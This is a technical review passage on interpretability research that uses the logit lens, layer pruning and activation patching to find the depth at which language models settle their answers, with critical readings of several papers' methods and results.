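If we skip one of the three layers, the other two contribute exactly what they did before, and later tokens are unaffected. A's probability falls from 88% to 73%, but A still wins. The logit lens shows the margin rising steadily from −1 to 2. On the measures of Csordás and colleagues, these look like three independent layers that refine a prediction, and the number of answers flipped by skipping a single layer would be zero. But if we skip all three, the margin stays at −1 and the model answers B.

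## Removing late layers in multiple-choice questions

Skipping layers one at a time can't show whether several late layers determine the answer together, so some researchers remove many layers at once. They often test the shortened model on multiple-choice questions, where it only has to pick one of a few letters and the right answer is known.

### The Hard Decision Layer

One of the strongest claims that models settle early on multiple-choice questions rests only on logit lens readings. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) give a model a question with four lettered options, in a prompt that ends just before the answer letter. They apply the logit lens after every layer and rank the four letters by their logits, ignoring all other tokens. For each layer, they then average the rank of the model's final answer over all questions.

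The Hard Decision Layer is the layer at which this average improves most, which means that it drops furthest toward 1. (The printed formula has the subtraction the wrong way round and would select the layer with the largest rise.)

The researchers tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets, using 100 random questions from each. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions:

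| Model | Hard Decision Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Average rank of the final choice at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% | 1.52 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% | 1.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% | 1.36 |

Qwen fits the claim well. An average rank of 1.01 over 100 questions means its final choice already ranked first on 99 of them and second on the other. The layer was 25 on all four datasets, and accuracy never rose by more than 3 points after that layer.

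Llama fits this pattern much less well. On three of the datasets the layer is 18, but accuracy rises by another 14 to 17 points after it. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions, the average rank of Llama's final choice at layer 18 was still 1.97. No option can rank below fourth, so a different option must have been ahead on at least 33 of the 100 questions. On the fourth dataset, SuperGPQA, the layer is 23, and accuracy drops from 41% to 32% after it. The captions are also inconsistent about whether the accuracies before and after the layer are for single layers or are averages over all the layers on each side. If they are averages, Llama's accuracy at layer 18 was probably lower still on the three datasets where it keeps rising.

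Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also found that the layer stayed the same with three or five options, and that fine-tuning moved it in only one of eight cases, from 23 to 18 for Llama on SuperGPQA. The labels made more difference. When Qwen had to choose between 1, 2, 3 and 4, its accuracy rose by only 2 points after layer 25, compared with 20 points when the same questions used roman numerals. So even in Qwen, how much the late layers seem to add depends on how the options are labelled.

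In the paper, the researchers never skip, ablate or patch a layer, but they conclude that one could remove the layers above the Hard Decision Layer without harming multiple-choice performance. For Llama, that would be up to 43.75% of the model. Their own logit lens results count against this. Applying the logit lens after layer 18 is the same operation as exiting there, and with that exit Llama would get about 63 CommonsenseQA questions right, compared with 80 for the full model. Qwen would lose almost nothing by exiting after layer 25 if we compare only the four answer letters, but some other token could still outrank all of them.

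### Removing layers until accuracy collapses

In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined such readings with layer removal to explain why a model can lose layer after layer with little effect on its accuracy and then suddenly fail. They studied Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B, which have 32 layers each, and Qwen3-4B, which has 36. Llama2-7B dates from 2023 and is mainly of historical interest.

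Their main measure is the decision margin, DM(l). For each question, they apply the logit lens after layer l and subtract the highest logit among the wrong options from the logit of the right one. They then average this difference over all questions. Unlike the logit margin, the decision margin is always computed for the right answer, whether or not the model chooses it.

In the intact models, the decision margin is negative in the lower layers and turns positive within a few layers. Shi and colleagues call the depth where it crosses zero the transition point, and place it at layer 18 in Llama3-8B, 19 in Llama2-7B and 30 in Qwen3-4B. They call the layers before it the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase.

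The model is active during the Silent Phase. In roughly the first 13 layers of Llama3-8B, the lens ranks the same option first on nearly every question, a default of the kind described earlier. Between layers 13 and 18, the leading option begins to vary from question to question.

To choose which layers to remove, the researchers use a score called Block Influence. For one token it is

1 − cos(h(l−1), h(l)),

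where cos is the cosine of the angle between the layer's input and its output, with negative values set to zero. The score is near 0 if the layer barely changes the direction of the residual stream. The researchers add up the scores over all tokens in a sample of 256 questions and remove the layer with the lowest total. Then they test the smaller model, recompute the scores for the remaining layers and repeat. If a removal lowers accuracy by more than a set amount, they return to the full model, remove the same number of layers at once, and continue from there.

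In Llama3-8B, this procedure first removes layers 24, 23, 22 and 21, counting from 0. After one restart and eleven removals, layers 18 to 28 are gone. The twelfth removal takes layer 17, and Shi and colleagues then count the model as collapsed. In a collapsed model, the decision margin stays negative through the last layer, and the predictions stay near one default option. Shi and colleagues conclude that the Decisive Phase is largely redundant, but that the model cannot reach the transition without the Silent Phase.

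The paper supports this with a correlation of −0.96 between the transition layer and the share of layers that a model can lose before it collapses. Each data point is a pair of a model and a task, but there are only three models. The two Llama models have their transition at layer 18 or 19 and Qwen3-4B has its transition at layer 30, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between them.

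Fine-tuning partly restored the positive margin when 37.5% of Llama3-8B's layers were removed. When 40.6% or 43.8% were removed, it improved the margin but didn't make it positive. The fine-tuning lasted three epochs, and a longer run might improve the margin further.

### Whether the phase or the number of layers matters

Llama3-8B has already lost eleven layers when the procedure reaches its Silent Phase, so the collapse could come from losing an essential early layer or from having too few layers left. Shi and colleagues also removed only single layers or pairs near the transition, leaving the rest of the model intact, which helps separate these explanations. The table gives the accuracy in percent for four of their seven tasks and the average over all seven.

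| Layers removed | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 82.8 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 80.3 | 74.8 |
| 17 | 72.3 | 47.4 | 57.0 | 80.6 | 68.7 |
| 18 | 81.7 | 65.0 | 61.4 | 80.9 | 73.7 |
| 19 | 82.7 | 71.9 | 64.7 | 79.9 | 75.9 |
| 17 and 18 | 55.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 77.1 | 59.2 |
| 18 and 19 | 65.7 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 66.6 |

Layer 17 matters more than its neighbours. But layer 16 is also in the Silent Phase, and removing it does about as little harm as removing layer 18 or 19. The fourth layer that the procedure removes from Qwen3-4B is layer 2, deep in the Silent Phase, yet the paper counts the resulting model as not collapsed. So we can't tell from a layer's phase alone whether the model can do without it.

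Removing layers 18 and 19 together lowers accuracy far more than removing either one alone. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy is about 82% with either layer removed and 66% with both removed. The two layers probably do some of the same work, so removing one at a time understates what they contribute.

The damage also depends on the task. PIQA, WinoGrande and BoolQ offer only two options, and their scores vary by about 5 points or less across all the removals. Scores on the four-option tasks change much more. Layer 17 may help the model choose between four letters and be less important for answering questions in general. WinoGrande is uninformative here, though, because its accuracy is near the 50% expected from guessing.

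In another test, Shi and colleagues added random noise to the states at different depths. Small amounts in the Silent Phase sharply reduced the decision margin, while the Decisive Phase withstood larger amounts. This result doesn't depend on how they chose which layers to remove, so it is separate evidence that the late states are more robust. However, noise added early also passes through more layers, so it has more chances to disturb the answer.

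### Why the two papers report different depths

Both papers studied a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a version of Qwen3-4B. Both identified layer 18 in Llama, although one used Llama 3.1 and the other Llama 3. In Qwen, which has 36 layers, the Hard Decision Layer is 25 and the transition point is 30.

The Hard Decision Layer is where the average rank of the option that the model will choose changes most steeply, while the transition point is where the average margin for the correct option crosses zero.

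Suppose that after some layer the right option leads by 1 on seven out of ten questions, and a wrong option leads by 3 on the other three. The decision margin is (7 − 9)/10 = −0.2, so the model is still in its Silent Phase, even though 70% of its answers are right. If later layers widen the seven correct leads from 1 to 3 and don't change the other three, the decision margin rises to (21 − 9)/10 = 1.2. The model passes its transition point, but its answers stay the same.

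A model can also settle on its answers without having a transition point. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, the intact Llama2-7B picks an option every time, but it performs so poorly on the task that its decision margin is negative at every layer.

Differences in questions, prompts and model versions could also contribute to the five-layer gap. For these reasons, the agreement on layer 18 for Llama is weaker confirmation than it looks. In Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's readings, many of Llama's answers still change after that layer.

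### How the choice of layers affects the result

The layers chosen by Block Influence are those that change the state least, so they are not a representative sample of the late layers. The same is true of the layers that engineers skip for speed.

The procedure never removed the last three layers of Llama3-8B, even when it had removed half of the model's layers. It also kept the last two layers of Llama2-7B and the last three of Qwen3-4B, which are half of Qwen3-4B's six-layer Decisive Phase. The restarts add another selection effect, because they let the researchers abandon a sequence of removals when accuracy falls sharply. That suits their aim of finding how many layers can be removed, but it makes the models look as robust as possible.

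A layer with a low score can also have a large effect on the answer. Suppose the state has two components, one of size 100 that doesn't affect the answer and one that holds the margin of A over B. A layer that changes the state from (100, −1) to (100, 1) has a Block Influence of only 0.0002, yet it changes the answer from B to A. The score also adds up all the tokens in the question, while the answer depends on the state at the last position. Shi and colleagues saw a sign of this difference in a collapsed Llama3-8B with half its layers removed. The state after its last layer most resembled layer 24 of the intact model when averaged over tokens, but layer 9 at the position where the model gives its answer.

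An earlier study, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the rule for choosing layers can matter. The researchers removed groups of consecutive layers from models released in 2023. To remove n layers, they chose the group of n whose input and output were most similar at the last token, measured by the angle between the two. They then usually "healed" the model by briefly fine-tuning it on ordinary web text.

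On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark with four options per question, accuracy stayed roughly level as layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models of the time. Healing helped only modestly, so many of these models could lose a large group of deep layers and keep most of their score even without it.

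The researchers then tried a simpler rule on Llama 2 70B, keeping the final layer and removing the ones just below it, from the top down. Without healing, accuracy on MMLU and on the yes/no questions of BoolQ soon dropped to near chance. With healing, the two rules gave similar results. So the model could work without a well-chosen group of deep layers immediately, but it needed retraining to work without the deepest ones. The results before healing are more relevant to where the intact model settles on its next token, because retraining can teach the remaining layers to do something new.

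Gromov and colleagues also advise against removing the final layer. In nearly all their models, groups of layers that included it had some of the largest differences between input and output. The final layer may do something that no other layer does, such as putting the state into the form the output matrix needs.

Testing every possible group of consecutive layers avoids choosing groups by similarity. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) did this in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, skipping each group in turn as Qwen3-8B answered questions from six subject areas of MMLU-Pro. Groups that combined layers from before and after layer 6 were essential. At about layer 25, skipping changed from harmful to roughly neutral. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B both have 36 layers, so this boundary is at the same depth as the smaller model's Hard Decision Layer. That is encouraging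 for the claim about Qwen, though Westerhoff and colleagues stress that they tested only one model on one benchmark.

### Steady accuracy and changing answers

These removal results all measure accuracy, which can stay level while individual answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (*Accuracy is Not All You Need*, 2024) repeated the removal of late layers on Llama 2 13B and compared its MMLU answers with those of the intact model. At first, accuracy hardly changed, but the share of changed answers grew almost in proportion to the number of layers removed.

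Their count includes only answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The flip rate as defined here also includes changes from one wrong option to another, so it would be higher. For models they compressed by storing the weights less precisely, including those changes raised the MMLU count by 43%.

Gains and losses can balance even though three of the four options are wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the gap in probability between the two leading options. The gap tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so its wrong answers are easier to change. In one compressed version of Llama 2 13B, 9% of the right answers changed, compared with 17% of the wrong ones. Typically, more than a third of the wrong answers that change become right, because the model doesn't give the remaining options equal probability. These percentages come from compression, not layer removal,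 but the same reasoning applies to any disturbance that mostly affects answers where the two leading options have similar probabilities.

Steady accuracy after a removal is therefore weak evidence that the model had already settled on its answers. Shi and colleagues also report average margins and the frequency of each option, but these don't show how many answers changed either.

Removing the layers did affect their margins. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, the decision margin at the end of the model fell steadily as they removed layers, until it became negative. Accuracy depends on which option is ahead, so a gradual loss of margin can look like a sudden collapse. Gromov and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their healed models. The loss on ordinary text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose slowly and smoothly through the range where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

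The answer letters can also distort the results. Westerhoff and colleagues searched for combinations of skipped and repeated layers that would make a model answer particular questions correctly. On MMLU-Pro, the combinations they found were fitted to the position of the right answer in the list, not to the content of the question. Removing layers can therefore change an answer by changing the model's bias toward certain letters. It can also leave an answer unchanged because the model happens to default to that letter once the layers are removed. Repeating the test with the options shuffled would expose both effects.

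### Mathematics and open answers

Gromov and colleagues found that removing any number of layers from Llama 2 70B lowered its scores on the maths word problems of GSM8K and the multiple-choice questions of HellaSwag. They suggest that deep layers matter less for recalling knowledge than for reasoning. GSM8K also requires the model to write out a solution, which alone could explain the drop on that task. To check this, they had the pruned models write out their reasoning on MMLU, and accuracy again stayed level over a wide range of removals. But the intact model scored only about 43% in this format, against 69% when it answered directly, so it had less accuracy to lose.

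Newer models also lose their mathematical ability when layers are removed. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then retrained them on answers generated by the intact versions. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks, but its GSM8K score fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Full retraining on GSM8K's training problems raised that score to only 51.5%.

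Long written solutions only partly explain this. Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers from Llama and asked it to evaluate expressions such as (7 + 5) − 6, scoring only the first token of the answer. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed a layer near the middle of the model. This is good evidence that removing layers damages arithmetic itself, though in Llama the damage seems to come from losing middle layers rather than the last ones.

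The scoring method can change which layers seem to matter on the same questions. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the given options, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially. That differs from what Gromov and colleagues found with written reasoning on MMLU, perhaps because their older model was much larger or had a low score to begin with.

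A list of options also shows the model the right answer, so a damaged model can sometimes pick an answer it can no longer produce. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They removed half of the individual weights of Qwen3-8B, rather than whole layers, and compared its answers to the same questions before and after, in several languages. Of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly both with and without options, 28% were ones where the damaged model could still pick the right option but could not produce the answer without options. For English, the share was 12%.

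Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427". The damaged model wrote "the 15th century" but still chose the correct option from a list, even though the first token of the correct answer had dropped to third place. If removing layers has the same effect, a multiple-choice test could show no change on a question where the model's top-ranked token has changed.

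## Swapping in internal states from a different prompt

State patches avoid the problem of default answers because they insert information that favors a specific alternative answer. Researchers usually run them as a depth sweep, making the same patch after each layer in turn and recording how far the output moves toward the other prompt's answer.

### How to read a depth sweep

When a model is asked "What is the capital of Italy?", researchers can replace its state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from a counterfactual prompt. This patch changes the answer only at low depths, and the depth where it stops changing the answer shows when the model has passed on the word's information. Patching the final position instead changes the answer only at high depths. The depth where this effect starts shows when enough information has reached that position to determine the answer.

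We know both ends of each curve before running the experiment. The output matrix uses only the final position's state after the last layer, so patching that state must produce the counterfactual answer in every model. That result is therefore no evidence about where the model settles. Patching the final position below the first layer does nothing if both prompts end in the same token. At the source word, a patch below the first layer turns one question into the other, and a patch after the last layer has no effect. The experiment can only show where each curve moves between its ends, and how steeply.

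In some models the source curve has to reach zero much earlier. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) points out that one of its tested models, Gemma-4-E4B-it, has 42 layers, and the last 18 reuse what earlier layers prepared for attention. From layer 23 on, no later computation uses the states at non-final positions, so patching them has no effect, whatever the task. When choosing where to patch at the final position, the paper considers only layers up to 90% of the depth, which avoids the layers where a flip is most nearly guaranteed.

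Patching every position at once is uninformative for a similar reason. It turns the rest of the run into the counterfactual run, so the answer flips at any depth. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) therefore patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice. A coding error can also guarantee an effect. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), a mismatch in how StableLM-2 stores its layers made every patch import a nearly final state, so the correct token "recovered" at every depth.

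The two curves can move at different depths. Suppose layer 3 of a ten-layer model copies the country to the question mark, and layer 7 copies it from there to the final position. After layers 3 to 6, patching either the country or the final position has no effect, because the question mark holds the information. Punctuation seems to play this role in some models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) found in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* that punctuation tokens were both necessary and sufficient for preserving performance in multiple layers of GPT-2, but that results differed starkly between models.

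Many sweeps report a normalised margin instead of a flip rate. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches models that read charts, defines it as

R = (M_p − M_c) / (M_o − M_c),

where M is the margin of the original answer over the counterfactual one in the original run (o), the counterfactual run (c) and the patched run (p). The patch copies original states into the counterfactual run, so R is 0 if it changes nothing and 1 if it restores the whole margin.

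The answer can flip at a value of R other than 0.5. With margins of 4.5 and −7.5, as in the four-layer toy model, a patch has to close 62.5% of the gap to restore the original answer, but only 37.5% to flip it in the other direction. The answer can therefore flip at different depths in the two directions, even if information arrives at the same rate in both.

### Giving "Italy" the state of "France"

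Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, ran the country experiment on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B. These 32-layer models date from 2023, so the exact depths may not apply to newer models. The dataset had 194 countries with their capitals. The researchers randomly paired countries whose names take the same number of tokens, and replaced the whole residual stream at the country's tokens with the state from the same layer in the paired country's prompt.

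Each model had a clear transition point. Swaps below that point changed the answer from Rome to Paris, but after it the answer stayed Rome. The swap had no effect in the top third of the layers, which begins around layer 21.

This patch leaves any copies of "Italy" at later tokens untouched, so it can't show that the final position has stopped using the rest of the prompt. In another experiment that comes closer to showing this, they replaced the states at all earlier positions with random vectors of the same length and let the remaining layers run. On the capitals questions, the models did as well as the intact ones when the replacement was made in roughly the top 30% of the layers, so by then the final position apparently contained the information needed to answer.

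On sums of single-digit numbers, however, Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, was robust to the random vectors only in about the top 10% of its layers. When the researchers skipped attention from a given layer upward, its accuracy dropped to chance in all cases. So the depth at which a model stops needing the earlier tokens depends on the task.

The final position's feed-forward parts kept running in these experiments, so even for capitals, the results don't show that the answer is settled two thirds of the way up. Ben Artzy and Schwartz themselves propose that the upper layers process the information the lower ones have gathered.

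### "So", "yet" and the last token

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, patched both kinds of position. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ____ to run this morning" and asked it to choose between "able" and "unable". In the counterfactual prompt, "so" replaces "yet", or the reverse, which changes the right answer. Of the 30 test items, they patched only those the model answered correctly.

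They also varied which component they patched. An attention patch replaces only what one layer's attention adds to the residual stream, so it is a kind of contribution patch. A block-output patch replaces the residual stream after the layer, so it is a state patch. The table lists what they patched and what Ben Artzy and Schwartz patched.

| Study | Position | What the patch replaces | Where it changes the answer |
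|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Artzy and Schwartz | Country name | Residual stream | Up to about two thirds of the depth |
| Bhattacharyya and Wein | "So" or "yet" | Attention output | Early to middle layers |
| Bhattacharyya and Wein | "So" or "yet" | Residual stream | Similar, with no lasting effect higher up |
| Bhattacharyya and Wein | Last token | Attention output | Later middle layers, then no longer |
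| Bhattacharyya and Wein | Last token | Residual stream | From about layer 15 |

The two curves for the last token differ because a state patch transfers all the information accumulated there so far, while an attention patch transfers only what one layer's attention adds. Attention patches therefore work in the layers where attention is bringing in the relevant information, and state patches start to work once enough of it has accumulated.

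Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the higher layers are passive and that swapping their activations cannot reverse the output. That may be true of the attention outputs, but it can't be true of the residual stream at the last token, where a patch after the final layer must reverse the answer. The location of the flip, near layer 15, is approximate because the test used few items and allowed only two answers. Their measurements also suggest that higher layers still affect the margin, since the attention output of layer 22 mostly pushes toward "able".

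### Following a name through an encoder

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, measured both curves on the same questions and checked them with another method. Their model, Laya, is a 28-layer encoder that chooses among answer options instead of predicting the next token. Each position can attend to tokens on both sides. Each option has a marker token followed by a name and a description. The model computes the option's score at the marker, which therefore has the same role as the final position in a language model.

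The researchers moved each name onto another option's description. On 320 questions, their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right description 90.3% of the time with the original names and 26.6% after the swap. They then copied states from the original run into the swapped one and measured what share of the lost margin this restored. Each value below is an average over 160 questions. The "selection" questions come from the two question types the researchers used to choose which components to study, and the "held-out" questions come from two other types.

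| After layer (counting from 0) | Markers, selection | Markers, held-out | Names, selection | Names, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 17 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

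Patching the names works until about layer 15, when patching the markers starts to work instead. The name curve starts below 1 partly because the researchers could patch only names with the same number of tokens in both runs, about 86% of them. Laya has two more layers after the encoder that mix all the positions, so the values at layer 24 are not guaranteed. Those layers could have used the names again, but the zeros there suggest that they don't.

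Khan and colleagues tested the same route with attention knockouts, which stopped each marker from attending to its own option's name in four neighbouring layers. Without the knockout, the model followed the name instead of the description on 66.9% of the questions after the swap. Blocking this attention in layers 14 to 17 lowered the figure to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question or the other options had little effect.

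The two methods agree well. The knockout at layer 16 had the largest effect of any single-layer knockout, 41.2 percentage points, and the marker curve also makes its biggest jump at that layer. The researchers had predicted that the model would read the names in the first third of the network, so they were not just confirming what they expected.

The knockouts also show something the patching curve can miss: information from the names keeps reaching the markers even after the markers' state is enough to restore most of the margin. On the held-out questions, patching the markers after layer 17 restored 88% of the margin, but blocking layers 18 to 21 still reduced how often the model followed the name, from 75.0% to 57.5%.

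Patching the markers at low layers can fail even if the markers hold the relevant information. Simple classifiers could identify the name from the marker states from layer 0 on, but patching those states did almost nothing before layer 13. Khan and colleagues explain that information from the swapped names enters the markers again in layers 13 to 16, which undoes an earlier patch. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model, using trained vectors in front of a prompt to change a Gemma model's answers. In one group of 24 cases, restoring the normal states of all prompt tokens at one layer recovered 0.786 of the margin, but restoring only the last token's state recovered 0.012.

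### Patching groups of layers

A single-layer contribution patch can have no effect when several layers deliver the same information, so researchers also patch groups. To replace what a whole group adds, take the state h(a) entering the group and add the counterfactual run's change across it:

h(a) + [h_cf(b) − h_cf(a)],

where a and b are the depths just below and at the top of the group, and cf marks the counterfactual run. A state patch at b would use h_cf(b) alone.

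Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, patched groups of layers differently. They were training models to predict the results of patching experiments and needed many examples in which the answer changed. They divided Llama-3.1-8B into four groups of 8 layers and Qwen3-8B into four groups of 9. For one token, they averaged the counterfactual states over a group and inserted that average at every layer in it.

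If they had inserted each layer's own state instead of the average, the result would be easy to match to a single layer in a depth sweep. At the final position, each insertion overwrites the one before, so patching layers 8 to 15 would act like patching layer 15 alone. At a source word, other positions start reading the imported state near the bottom of the group, so the same patch would take effect about as early as a patch at layer 8 alone. Averaging makes the result harder to match to a layer. It also produces a state that the model would not normally compute, so some answers may change because of that mismatch.

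The paper's counts of changed and unchanged answers can't serve as flip rates either, because Li and colleagues filtered the examples to balance the two outcomes. They say that most answers would otherwise have stayed the same. For the last token of the subject in Llama's training examples, 1,101 answers changed and 102 didn't in layers 0 to 7, while 64 changed and 114 didn't in layers 24 to 31. The 64 cases show that such patches can occasionally change an answer even in the top quarter of the network, but not that the model was still reading the subject correctly there.

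### Gradual readings and abrupt flips

*We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (2026) claims that the switch happens at a similar relative depth in different models. It reports that swapping residual-stream states in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B causes negligible changes below 62–71% of the depth and immediate flips from there on. The preprint is on Zenodo, a public repository that does not peer-review uploads. Another Zenodo record, *Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment*, has the same abstract and is not a replication.

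The controls include random changes of matched size, replacing a state with itself, and shuffling positions. None of them matched the main effect, which helps rule out that any disturbance would flip the answer. But if the swaps are made at the final position, swapping in the other prompt's state at the top layer must flip the answer, and replacing a state with itself must not. Some difference between the two is therefore guaranteed, so the informative result is the depth at which it begins.

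The 62–71% range may not hold for other models and tasks. The flip in the "so" and "yet" experiment comes at about half of Llama's depth, and in Laya the markers become sufficient at around 60%. These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't contradict the preprint's three measurements.

The preprint claims more broadly that gradual readouts and abrupt flips measure different things, and that internal states change continuously with depth while what it calls causal commitment does not. The first claim is sound because a probe (a classifier trained on internal states), like the logit lens, shows what someone can decode but not whether the model uses it. In Laya, probing and patching results differ by more than a dozen layers.

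But abrupt flips don't show that commitment is abrupt. Suppose each layer of a ten-layer model adds the same amount of evidence, so that moving the patch up by one layer lowers the original answer's margin by 1. If the margin starts at 5.5, it is 0.5 with a patch after layer 5 and −0.5 with a patch after layer 6. The answer flips between those layers even though layer 6 adds no more evidence than any other. If every prompt in the test starts with a margin between 5.1 and 5.9, the flip rate jumps from 0 to 100% in one layer.

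A fair test compares two continuous measures, such as the logit-lens margin and the margin after a patch, on the same prompts. The preprint reports a large transfer of margin at the threshold, which is better evidence than the flips. Laya's marker curve is also continuous, and on the selection questions it jumps from 0.41 to 0.90 at one layer, so some transitions are steep. But it had already risen from 0.04 to 0.33 at layer 13, so even there the information arrives in more than one step.

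Haim and McNamee (2026) offer some independent support for a change of phase. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, they combine geometric measurements with interventions and describe a transition from processing the context to forming the prediction. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) connects probes and interventions more directly by removing only the directions that a probe uses and comparing the damage with the effect of removing random directions. Khan and colleagues tried a version of this with one direction and saw no change, but their edit was weaker than the random one, so the result is hard to interpret.

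### Combining a patch with a skip

Like any test of sufficiency, a patch can't show that later layers are unnecessary. If a patch after layer 15 flips the prediction, layers 16 and up still run. They may have to convert the imported state into a form that the output matrix can use, or carry a choice from one position to another. Jacopin, who argues that small models settle on a token early, also describes attention heads that route the early decision to the output.

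To find out whether the model needs a particular group of upper layers for that work, one can patch and skip in the same run. The usual definition of a patched run, set out for example in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), leaves room for this, since the rest of the computation simply continues from the replaced values. For a 32-layer model, a patch after layer 15 and a skipped group of layers 20 to 27, each pair of prompts needs eight runs:

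1. Run both prompts intact and check that they give different answers.
2. Swap the final-position states after layer 15 in both directions, with every layer running.
3. Repeat both swaps while skipping layers 20 to 27 at the final position.
4. Skip the same layers on both prompts without a swap.

If the answer follows the imported state in step 2 and still does so in both directions in step 3, the model doesn't need the skipped group to turn that state into the right token. If both imported states lead to the same answer in step 3, or to an unrelated token, the model needed the group to tell them apart or to produce the answer.

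The swap must be tested in both directions because the model may have a default answer. In the four-layer toy model, skipping layer 3 gives Paris whether the state imported after layer 1 comes from the Louvre prompt or the Colosseum prompt, so without that layer the answer no longer depends on the state. If only the Louvre state had been tested, layer 3 would have looked unnecessary.

Step 4 separates the effect of the imported state from that of the rest of the prompt. A run with the France state in the Italy prompt differs from the plain France run only in the information the upper layers can still read from earlier positions. If the two runs have different margins when the same layers are skipped, the remaining upper layers are still using that information.

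The skipped group shouldn't include every layer above the patch, because the output would then be just the logit-lens reading of the imported state, which is available from the counterfactual run without any patch. It is more informative to start with a small group, enlarge it step by step while still running the last few layers, and record the margins each time.

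## Cases in which late layers change the answer

Many of the results so far suggest that a model reaches its answer about two thirds of the way through its layers and that the remaining layers mostly strengthen it. On some tasks, though, the late layers seem to change a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse. The evidence for this is uneven, because part of it comes only from lens readings and some of the interventions do something different from what their names suggest.

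### False examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, then a new text to classify. The examples' labels were all correct in one version and consistently swapped in another, so that every favourable film review, for instance, was labelled "negative". The eleven models date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 20 billion parameters, so the numbers are out of date.

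The accuracy of the lens readings tended to rise with depth when the examples were correct. When the examples were false, accuracy rose in the same way at first but then fell, so the middle layers gave better answers than the full model. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two curves diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

The researchers zeroed all the late layers, then only their attention parts, then only their feed-forward parts, to find which parts were responsible. The table gives the average percent accuracy with false examples over 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 percentage points.

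| Model | Intact | No late layers | No late attention | No late feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

Zeroing all the late layers is the same as an early exit, so that column only repeats a lens reading. The attention column adds new information because the feed-forward parts still ran. In GPT-J, late attention accounts for nearly all of the 10-point loss, and removing it lowered the score by only about 1 point when the examples were right. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, no removal made a clear difference.

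The researchers adjusted these percentages for each model's general preference among the labels. With two labels, an answer counts as right if the right label's probability is higher than that label's median probability over the dataset. So the percentages don't measure how often the top token changes.

They then looked for individual attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part. On a separate toy dataset, they picked the five heads in GPT-J that attended most to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. Zeroing these five, about 1% of all heads, reduced the accuracy gap between right and false examples by 38.9% on average over the 14 real datasets. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. This is good evidence that a few late heads copy the false labels, since the researchers chose the heads without using the test datasets.

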